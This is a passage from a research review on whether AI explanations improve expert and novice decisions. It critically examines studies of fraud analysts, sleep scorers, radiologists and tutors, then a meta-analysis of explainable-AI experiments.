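| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

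The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds (p = .0001), mostly, it seems, because analysts escalated fewer orders. Each escalation adds 600 seconds, so the drop from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders saved about 22 seconds per order. The analysts saved the other 6 seconds or so on their own reviews. The score also raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = .03), but regret hardly changed, because the analysts declined fewer legitimate customers, which is the cheaper mistake, and caught about the same share of frauds.

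Explanations made the analysts slower again, by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (p = .01) and 14 with TreeInterpreter (p = .03). No explanation significantly changed regret or accuracy. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition but also the worst regret, so a researcher who measured only accuracy could have recommended the most expensive option.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that explanations slowed the analysts than that they had no benefit. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and approved frauds account for most of the regret, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Still, nothing suggests it missed a benefit, since the analysts caught fewer frauds with every kind of explanation than with the score alone.

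The explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They were also more likely to say they had enough information. But they didn't escalate fewer orders, although people who were really more certain might be expected to.

### What the placebos and interviews add

The placebo explanations led to about the same regret as the real ones. Unlike the hotel-review heatmaps, the real explanations had brought no gain, so the placebos are more useful for explaining the delay. Irrelevant facts slowed the analysts about as much as real reasons did (p = .08 compared with the score alone), which suggests that the analysts spent the extra time reading and checking another panel, whatever it contained.

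The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the placebos. They were less confident with them than with real explanations, and they rated the available information lower than when they had no explanation, although the order data and score were still on the screen. But they didn't escalate more often, and their regret didn't differ significantly.

In interviews described in the preprint, the three analysts said they used the explanations differently. One used them as pointers to parts of the order, as long as they usually matched experience. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and double-checked them. They wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the order, much as Fok and Weld recommend, and a record of how accurate such explanations had been.

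The experiment itself may have caused some of the delay. At least some analysts checked the values in the explanations against the order, which they might not have had time to do on a normal working day. One said the experiment was much less stressful than live work because there were far fewer orders to get through.

### Three analysts and a fixed order

Only three analysts were available for this retailer, so the researchers could not have recruited more without leaving the real setting. They randomised orders instead of people, which provides good evidence about how these three analysts work. They also adjusted for differences between the analysts and still found the same changes in speed, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually slow person. But no adjustment can show how a fourth analyst would have reacted, especially when the first three used the explanations so differently.

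Another problem is that the analysts always started with the order data alone, then got the score, then the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Practice could therefore account for some of the speed gained with the score. It could also explain why TreeSHAP was slower than random features, since the analysts may have learned to ignore the panel by the end. But practice should also have made the analysts faster when the explanations arrived, and they became slower, so the delay is more believable than the earlier gain in speed.

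The analysts also got no feedback during the experiment. In their normal work they find out about their mistakes and receive periodic reviews, which might help them gradually learn when an explanation is worth reading.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved decisions once the analysts had the score, so the two differ less on explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they describe their conclusion as drastically different from the earlier one. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

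The effect of the score did reverse. It lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by 5.6 in the second. One obvious suspect is the share of fraudulent orders, because it changes how much each kind of mistake counts towards accuracy. A rough calculation can test this by applying the analysts' error rates from 2021 to a set of orders with 15% fraud, all of equal value:

| What the analysts saw in 2021 | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
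|---|---|---|
| Order data | 77% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 72% | 13.8% |
| Data, score and an explanation | 78–80% | 11.5–12.4% |

The score still looks harmful, and explanations still appear to undo the harm. So the new measure and the lower fraud rate don't fully account for the reversal, and the analysts' error rates must also have changed.

There are several possible reasons. The analysts were used to orders that were mostly legitimate, so they may have been too willing to approve when half were fraudulent. They could also now escalate orders that they would previously have had to guess on. They had already worked with the score and all three explanation methods in the first experiment. Chance may also have contributed, since the first two stages in 2021 had only 200 orders each.

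Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of this at once, so we can't tell which change mattered by comparing the two experiments. To find out, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time, for example by running both fraud rates with and without the option to escalate. The second experiment is still the better guide to what would happen at this retailer, because its conditions are closer to the analysts' real work.

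### Sleep scorers and two answer keys

The retailer eventually learned which orders were fraudulent, but in some expert work, experts disagree about the right answer and no later event settles it. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professional sleep scorers, who read overnight recordings of patients' brain waves, breathing and movement. All had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. Many other experts declined to take part, mainly because they worried about AI taking their jobs or about giving away their expertise.

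The scorers marked the start of each arousal, a brief disruption of sleep. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each scorer worked on about three hours of sleep from each of four patients, under four conditions. The AI either suggested arousals from the start or did so only after the scorer had finished alone, as a quality check. With either timing, it was either opaque or transparent. The opaque version showed only its suggestions, which makes it the AI-only arm. The transparent version also showed its confidence, its threshold for flagging an arousal, the most likely starting point, and feature attributions for the different signals.

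Unaided, the scorers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kraft and colleagues therefore used two answer keys. One was a consensus built from the scorers' unaided marks and the marks made earlier at the hospital. The other was the hospital's marks alone, which came from the dataset the developers had used to train the AI. Results for the quality checks are F1 scores, which combine the share of a scorer's marks that were right with the share of arousals the scorer found, with 1 as a perfect score.

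| | Consensus | Hospital's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Scorers after checking with the AI | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AI alone | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The AI helped the scorers considerably when their work was judged against the hospital's marks (p = .012), but not when it was judged against the consensus. By the consensus standard, they found more of the real arousals but also accepted more false ones. The simplest interpretation is that the AI led the scorers to mark recordings the way the hospital does. This could be useful to a clinic that wants consistent records, but it isn't evidence that the scorers became more accurate.

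The main result for transparency is an improvement of about 30% over opaque help during the quality check. Kraft and colleagues divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's own F1 on the same recording, which gave 0.90 with the transparent AI and 0.69 with the opaque one. But each condition used a different patient, the same one for every scorer, and the AI's F1 was lower on the patient in the transparent check (0.66) than on the one in the opaque check (0.75). That difference alone raises the ratio by about 14%, roughly half of the reported improvement.

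The other half comes from the scorers' own F1, which was 0.59 with the transparent AI and 0.52 with the opaque one. One patient may have been easier to score. When the AI helped from the start, scorers did slightly worse with the transparent version (0.54 against 0.58), again with different patients. Even if transparency helped, the experiment couldn't show whether the feature attributions or the confidence display was responsible.

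The timing results have the same weakness. Scorers worked faster with help from the start, and most preferred it, but they missed more arousals that way. Their counts fell short of the hospital's totals by about 24 percentage points more than they did after a quality check (p = .023). One scorer who worked with the opaque AI from the start looked only at the parts of the recording it had flagged. Seven of the eight scorers said they would use the system with minor changes or none.

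### Larger trials with clinicians

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had enough experts to randomise people instead of cases. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. This is close to a radiologist's job, though in a hospital they would have more information about the patient.

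One group worked alone, and the other three had advice from the language model GPT-4. It gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points |
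| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = .040). But the researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for each format, so its diagnoses differed too. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one extra case could have raised the radiologists' average by up to 5 points, even if nobody read the reasoning.

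Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in GPT-4's accuracy explained the advantage of showing its reasoning, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage (p = .016). When they kept only the cases on which all three versions were equally right or wrong, radiologists got 94.0% right with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. They note that the second check drops the cases on which the advice made the most difference. A cleaner experiment would have GPT-4 diagnose each case once, then show its reasoning to only half of the radiologists.

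Radiologists accepted 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its step-by-step reasoning. With the list, they accepted a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, which supports the researchers' belief that the reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes. But they accepted between 25% and 31% of wrong diagnoses without the reasoning, so there is no sign that it helped compared with the AI-only arm. GPT-4 alone also did better than any group of radiologists, so there was no complementary performance.

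*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a smaller but clearer benefit. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

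Results were less encouraging for brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through these conditions in sequence, so practice may have contributed to both gains.

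*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) also used a fixed sequence, with 28 clinicians working in breast cancer care. The clinicians read ten ultrasound images without AI, ten with the AI's diagnosis, and ten more at each of three further stages, which added probabilities, then the tumour's location, then the AI's confidence about that location. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. Since the more detailed explanations always came later, any change from one stage to the next could also reflect practice or tiredness. Varying the order of the AI-assisted stages between clinicians would have helped separate these effects without more participants.

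## Whether results from novices hold for other people and settings

An experiment has internal validity if the explanation caused the difference it measured. Random assignment, an AI-only arm and a reliable answer key all help ensure this. An experiment has external validity to the extent that its result holds for other people, tasks and systems. It can have internal validity without external validity. For example, written reasons may have helped online participants judge used-car prices but may not help professional dealers.

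A result from novices holds for other people if the explanation has the same effect on them, even if their scores differ. Suppose novices get 70% right with an AI's advice and 74% once they also see its reasons, while experts get 85% and 89%. The explanation adds 4 points for both groups, so a test on novices alone would have correctly predicted the gain for experts. If the experts scored 85% either way, the same test would have wrongly suggested that the explanation helps them. Statisticians call this second pattern an interaction, because the size of the effect depends on who takes part. Researchers have to compare the two groups' gains to find an interaction, and many papers on expertise don't include this comparison.

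Results from novices are enough for choosing between two explanations if the same explanation also works better for experts, even if the two groups gain different amounts.

### What changes between an experiment and everyday use

Domain knowledge could make explanations more useful or less. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites earlier evidence that people who have a sense of which features matter can use an explanation to spot the AI's errors. That would make explanations more useful to experts. But experts may already have noticed what an explanation points out. Workers who took part in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that a detailed explanation can slow down an expert, while a compressed one leaves a trainee without enough guidance.

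Knowing about AI is different from knowing about the task. Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, watched business-process analysts use plots that explained a model's predictions. Analysts with machine-learning experience understood the plots more easily but were more reluctant to act on them, because the plots mostly showed correlations rather than causes. An experiment that groups people only by profession would not reveal this difference between analysts.

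Higher stakes might make people read an explanation more carefully, or make them distrust the AI whatever it shows. Online participants often don't read carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study whose designers wrongly assumed that everyone would look at every explanation in detail. If doctors would read explanations that online workers skip, experiments with online workers understate the effect of those explanations, whether helpful or harmful. There is little evidence that stakes matter, though. Explanations of visual puzzles had no visible benefit even when students were paid 10 shekels per right answer. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compared advising with medicine and found no evidence that performance affected trust differently in the two fields, but it measured trust, not decisions.

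A professional who is accountable for a decision may check the AI's reasons more closely, or may follow the AI because a mistake made with official software is easier to defend. In *From Tool to Agent*, workers who made the final decisions said they judged the AI's help against their own expertise, and those in healthcare said they cared about avoiding serious errors as well as finding the most likely answer. These self-reports can't show which reaction is more common.

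Time pressure should make long explanations less useful. In the tutoring experiment described below, people took 6 or 7 seconds per decision with the AI's verdict alone and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation. The difference hardly matters to someone making 100 decisions once, but for someone with 1,000 cases to clear in a day, 5 extra seconds per case adds up to 83 minutes. But time pressure makes an explanation more valuable if it is quicker to read than the case itself, as ChatGPT's summaries of the Wikipedia paragraphs were.

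A different base rate can reverse a result even if people behave the same way. Experimenters often include about as many positive cases as negative ones so that participants see enough of each. Suppose an explanation helps people catch an extra 10% of melanomas but also makes them raise false alarms on an extra 4% of harmless moles. If half of the cases are melanomas, accuracy rises by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. If only 5% are, accuracy falls by 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3 points. Accuracy may be the wrong measure here, as it was for the fraud analysts, because missing a melanoma is much worse than raising a false alarm. The AI's error rate matters in a similar way, as the crossover between example meals and ingredient lists showed.

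Repeated use could also go either way, since people may learn to use an explanation well or learn to ignore it.

### Experiments that vary expertise

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested the same kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. Each person made 32 predictions, each time answering alone before seeing the model's prediction. Some saw only that prediction, and others also saw similar cases, a counterfactual, or one of two kinds of feature attribution.

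The researchers wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it when it deserved trust. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations met none of these goals on the forest task. On the reoffending task, showing how much each feature had contributed to the prediction met more of the goals than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals didn't seem to help people calibrate their trust.

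Wang and Yin chose the tasks because 83% of people in a pilot study said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. But their experiment compares two tasks rather than two kinds of people, and the tasks differ in other ways that could matter. People can also feel knowledgeable without being skilled, as the modest scores on reoffending in the experiment with anchors showed. The results are a good reason not to generalise from one task to another, but they are much weaker evidence about how a probation officer would respond.

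In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited two groups of doctors to compare them on the same task. One group was 106 radiologists. The other was 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients, six of whom were included in the analysis, with the help of written advice. On some X-rays, arrows also pointed to the area the advice was based on.

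The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = .120). Kraft and colleagues later cited this as showing that less experienced clinicians benefit most. But Gaube and colleagues report no test of whether the two gains differ, and the fact that only one is significant doesn't show that they do. The 2.3-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 3.5 points, estimated from the p-values, so it could easily be due to chance.

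The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they reached 94.6% accuracy in their best condition. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them considerably too. A more serious limitation is that the advice was always correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. Arrows that only made doctors more compliant would therefore have raised measured accuracy just as much. The less expert doctors also weren't novices in the usual sense, since they had medical degrees and a median of several years' experience.

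The study closest to a direct comparison between professionals and the public comes from tutoring. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of ability. Everyone first studied the same short guidelines, then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, with verdicts from GPT-4 that were right 80% of the time.

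| What participants saw | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, novices | Followed wrong verdicts, tutors | Followed wrong verdicts, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 69.6% | 71.4% | – | – |
| AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 70.7% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

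The novices followed the AI more than the expert tutors did, including when it was wrong, and were more accurate because it was usually right. But the explanations had about the same effect on both groups. Compared with the verdict alone, the three kinds of explanation added an average of 1.8 points to the tutors' accuracy and 1.7 points to the novices', and raised the rate of following wrong verdicts by about 5 points in each group. The close match is partly luck, since none of the three kinds had a significant effect on accuracy and each person saw only four wrong verdicts per condition. Still, an experiment on the novices alone would have led to the same conclusion about the explanations.

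The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without the AI, they did no better than the novices, and their average age was 22. The experiment is therefore better evidence that results can hold across recruitment sources than that they hold across skill levels.

Two other studies fit the same pattern, with reservations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's disease, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP scores. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. No group saw the prediction without the SHAP scores, so the prediction alone may explain the improvement. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested personalised investment advice. People with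 less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's recommendation, but there was no reliable evidence that the way the AI presented its advice affected them differently from people with more expertise.

Less expert people seem to follow AI more than experts do. Most of these experiments are too small to show whether an explanation changes their decisions more or less than it changes experts' decisions.

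Studies that use yes-or-no questions may also understate the difference between novices and experts, because participants can only accept or reject the AI's answer. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals through longer tasks. The experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while the novices more often handed the task to the AI and copied the result. An explanation is very unlikely to have the same effect on both ways of working.

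### Skin lesions and Blackjack

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran one experiment with experts and another with lay people. Both used a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts features that people have names for and then bases its answer on those features alone. For photographs of skin, the features were clinical signs such as "plaque" and "scale". For the card game Blackjack, they included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. The explanation was a list of the features the model predicted were present. Some participants could also change a feature with a slider and see whether the model's answer changed.

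| | Skin experiment | Blackjack experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology | 104 people, mostly university staff and students |
| Decision | Melanoma or a harmless growth | Take a card, stop or surrender |
| Amount of work | 10 images | 14 games with the AI's advice |
| AI's accuracy | 70% on these images | 99% or 81%, depending on the group |
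| Groups without explanations | None | 2 of 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 81% | 77% |
| Participants' accuracy | 78% | 84% |

The Blackjack experiment can show what explanations added, because some players saw only the AI's suggested move. Players who also saw the list of features agreed with the AI more often, at 84.5% against 79.8% with the better model and 73.9% against 70.4% with the worse one (p = .036 for the two together). They were also more accurate, at 91.0% against 84.6% with the better model and 81.4% against 78.1% with the worse one.

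Furby and colleagues write in their summary that closer agreement didn't significantly increase accuracy. That is true of the sliders (p = .27), but they report a significant gain for the list of features (p = .042). They used a one-sided test for that result; a two-sided test would give about .08, and each group had only about 13 people. The gain in accuracy can fairly be considered unproven, though the figures suggest a benefit.

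The sliders seemed to have opposite effects in the two experiments. Clinicians agreed with the AI somewhat less often on images where they moved a slider than on other images (78% against 82%), while players agreed more often (87% against 77%). Furby and colleagues suggest that the clinicians knew enough to treat the AI as a second opinion, while players who were unsure may just have followed it.

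That may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that the AI was wrong on 3 of the 10 skin images, so someone who examined it closely had good reason to disagree, whereas the better Blackjack model almost never made a mistake. Another is that the measure of agreement counts a match with any answer the AI gave, before or after the slider moved, which gives people who use the sliders more chances to agree. If only the AI's first answer counts, players agreed with it 77% of the time whether or not they moved a slider. Participants also chose when to use the sliders, and clinicians may have used them when they already doubted the AI.

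Because the people, the task and the AI all changed together, no analysis of these data can isolate the effect of expertise. Researchers could give medical students, general practitioners and dermatologists the same skin images and the same AI, each with and without explanations, to see whether the effect of explanations changes steadily with skill. This might be more informative than testing the original two groups in the same way, because most lay people would be close to guessing on skin images, and an explanation is little use to someone who can't check it.

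### Carrying a result over to a workforce

When researchers have measured an effect in several groups, they can estimate the effect in a different mixture of people by reweighting. If group *g* makes up a share *w*g of the workforce and the explanation changes its accuracy by Δg, the overall change is:

Δ = Σ wg × Δg

Suppose an explanation adds 6 points to novices' accuracy and takes 1 point off experts', perhaps because it distracts them. In a workforce that is one-fifth novices, the overall change is:

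0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 points

The large gain from the experiment has almost disappeared. The explanation breaks even when 6w = 1 − w, meaning that one-seventh of the workforce are novices. With fewer novices, it does harm on average.

The arithmetic is simple, but it needs several assumptions:

- **Someone has measured the effect on experts.** Without that figure, the novices' result leaves the answer wide open. If the effect on experts could be anything from −3 to 6 points, the overall effect could be anything from −1.2 to 6.
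- **The participants resemble the workers within each group.** People on Prolific, for example, may not represent new employees.
- **The shares count decisions, not people.** If novices are a fifth of the staff but handle only a tenth of the cases, the right weight is 0.1.
- **The cases, the AI and the working conditions are the same,** or the effect doesn't depend on them. Reweighting corrects for who the people are and for nothing else.
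- **People decide independently.** If experts review novices' decisions, they may already catch the mistakes that the explanation would have prevented.

If both groups' effects have a standard error of 2 points, the overall effect has a standard error of √((0.2 × 2)² + (0.8 × 2)²) = 1.65 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −2.8 to 3.6. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the experts' effect, because it has most of the weight. Recruiting enough novices to know their effect exactly would only narrow the interval from ±3.2 to ±3.1 points. For a workforce like this one, adding ten experts could reduce the uncertainty more than adding a thousand people online.

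### What a single session misses

Novices who use a system every day become experienced, but most experiments end within an hour. They therefore measure how an explanation affects people who are new to both the task and the AI.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from an AI's explanations. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew. On the second, they got either help from a simulated AI or only "correct" or "not quite" after answering. The third, without help, showed whether they had learned the fact.

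Three experiments, each with 221 to 268 people, tested different forms of help. The scores below show how much of the possible improvement on the first question people achieved, where 0 is no improvement and 1 is a perfect score.

| Help on the second question | Improvement with the help | Learning by the third question | Learning without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
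| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them anything. Gajos and Mamykina think this is because people had to work out which meal the explanation supported, whereas with a recommendation they could skip that reasoning. An experiment that stopped after the second question would have found similar benefits from all three.

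Gajos and Mamykina got the same explanation-only result when they repeated the experiment. Most of the original participants were paid Mechanical Turk workers, while the new ones were all unpaid volunteers who wanted to see their own scores, so the result also held for people with a different motivation. It was stronger for people who said they enjoyed thinking hard, who learned more than those who didn't (0.39 against 0.26, p = .02). But the AI was always right, and a wrong explanation might teach people something false. Gajos and Mamykina also caution that experts making consequential decisions might engage more deeply than their participants did.

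The content of an explanation also matters for learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose the best form of exercise for fictional characters. They made 5 choices alone, then 14 with one version of the AI or with no AI, then 5 more alone. Ordinary explanations listed the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive ones compared it with the wrong choice a lay person was most likely to make, for instance by explaining why running suited a character better than pilates.

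After adjusting for earlier scores, people who had seen the contrastive explanations got 47% of the last five choices right, compared with 32% for people who had never had an AI. They learned significantly more than people who had seen ordinary explanations, and were no less accurate while using the AI. Two kinds of explanation can therefore look equally good while people are using the AI but leave them with different skills afterwards.

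This explanation might not suit experts. The researchers predicted the likely mistake from online workers' choices, and a trained physiotherapist would make different mistakes or none. As novices improve, they may also stop needing an explanation written for their old misconceptions.

The average effect across the workforce also changes as novices learn. If half of the novices in the earlier example became experts within a year and responded to the explanation as current experts do, the average gain of 0.4 points would become a loss of 0.3 (0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 1). A firm might reasonably turn the explanation off for experienced staff and keep it for new ones.

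None of these experiments followed people for longer than one session, so "learning" here means remembering something a few minutes later. Losses of skill may take much longer to appear. Buçinca and colleagues cite a firm whose accountants had relied on software for years, and their lost skills became apparent only when the firm stopped using it.

### General mechanisms or misleading results?

Defenders of novice experiments can argue that these experiments study processes common to everyone, since professionals also have limited attention and need time to read. Some results support this argument. Showing people a model's weights distracted them from unusual apartments in three separate experiments. Explanations slowed down online participants, tutors and fraud analysts. They also raised confidence without improving accuracy among students solving visual puzzles and among fraud analysts.

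Critics reply that organisations need to know what will happen in their own workplace. Kraft and colleagues hold that compelling evidence for the usefulness of explanations has to come from experts doing their real work, and they put the share of evaluations that do this at about 5%. The critics' best argument may be that novice experiments can test the wrong kind of explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built an AI to estimate infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical accounts of how the model worked. When they gave the clinicians only predictions to see what they would ask for, the clinicians wanted to compare the AI's assessment with their own. An experiment comparing technical explanations on novices would not have revealed this. The team then considered showing clinicians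 which parts of the video carried the highest risk, so that they could rewatch those parts and judge for themselves.

The two sides are largely defending different claims. Experiments with novices are good evidence that an effect can happen, such as an explanation hiding an error from its readers. They can also refute a universal claim. Suppose a developer says that feature attribution helps people catch an AI's mistakes, and a well-run experiment finds that it doesn't help ordinary adults on a task they understand. The developer then has to say which people it does help, and why. But novice experiments are poor evidence of how much an explanation would help in a particular job, and sometimes even of whether it would help or hurt.

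Experiments with experts support claims about the size and direction of an effect, but only for similar experts in similar jobs. Results from three analysts at one online retailer may be a worse guide to radiologists than a large experiment with novices reading simple images, though probably neither is a good guide. A hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps will help its own radiologists has to test the heatmaps with those radiologists, using their usual cases, AI and time limits.

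## What the pooled studies and surveys show

Single experiments on explanations often give conflicting results, partly because many are too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate. The largest on this question, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pools 33 studies from 27 articles. It found that people decide considerably better with AI advice and an explanation than without help, but only very slightly better than with the advice alone.

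### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

Experiments use different tasks and scores, so analysts first convert each result to a standardised mean difference. Most use Hedges' g, which is slightly smaller than the ordinary version to correct for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences.

A random-effects model then assumes that each experiment has its own true effect:

dᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

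Here *d*ᵢ is the difference measured in experiment *i*, μ is the average true effect, *u*ᵢ is how far experiment *i*'s true effect lies from μ, and *e*ᵢ is chance error. If the chance error has variance *v*ᵢ and the true effects have variance τ², each experiment gets a weight of 1/(*v*ᵢ + τ²).

Suppose an experiment with 100 people finds a difference of 0.40 and one with 400 people finds no difference. If we assume both have the same true effect, the larger experiment gets four times the weight and the average is 0.08. If we instead allow the true effects to vary, with a variance (τ²) of 0.04, the larger experiment gets only 1.6 times the weight and the average is 0.15. Random-effects models give small experiments more influence in this way, which is a drawback if the small experiments are badly run.

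Differences among the true effects are called heterogeneity. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

*Q* measures how much the *k* results differ, and would average *k* − 1 if every experiment had the same true effect. The higher I² is, the less the average effect helps predict the effect in a new setting.

### A small average benefit

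Haag made two comparisons:

| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Results pooled | Standardised difference (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

With the spread of scores in the used-car experiment, an effect of 0.52 would be about 6 percentage points of accuracy, and 0.09 would be about 1 point. If the AI is right 75% of the time, people could gain that 1 point by following its advice 2 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Haag pooled only accuracy, and too few studies reported enough data to test whether the AI's accuracy mattered. The average therefore can't show whether people understood the explanations or merely became more compliant.

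The interval for the second comparison is probably a little too narrow. Its 68 results come from only 29 studies, because many studies tested several explanations against one control group. Haag divided each control group among these comparisons to avoid counting people twice, but otherwise treated the results as independent. The lower limit is 0.01, so a slightly wider interval would include zero.

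The effects also vary widely around the average. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If they follow a bell curve, explanations would improve accuracy in about two-thirds of settings and reduce it in the other third, with most effects between −0.3 and 0.5.

Haag found that much of this disagreement came from five unusual results. Without them, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average hardly changed, at 0.10. Explanations may therefore have nearly the same small effect in most settings. But removing the most extreme results makes almost any collection look more consistent, and chance alone would produce about three results this unusual out of 68.

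The type of explanation didn't account for the variation either. The average was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, a category in which Haag included anchors. Only the average for feature attribution was significantly above zero, but the three averages didn't differ significantly from each other (p = .49), so this is not evidence that feature attribution works best. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the mental work a task requires, and that the same type can suit one task and not another. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't measure how well each explanation suited its task. It also didn't cover explanations written by language models as a separate type, so the 0.09 is a poor guide to their effect.

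### Risk of bias and missing studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. The checklist covers assignment to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting of results. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

| Risk of bias | Benefit over AI advice alone |
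|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The three groups differed significantly (p = .02). The estimate from low-risk studies was compatible with no effect (interval −0.04 to 0.14). Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall average to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), so the evidence for any average benefit depends partly on the weakest studies.

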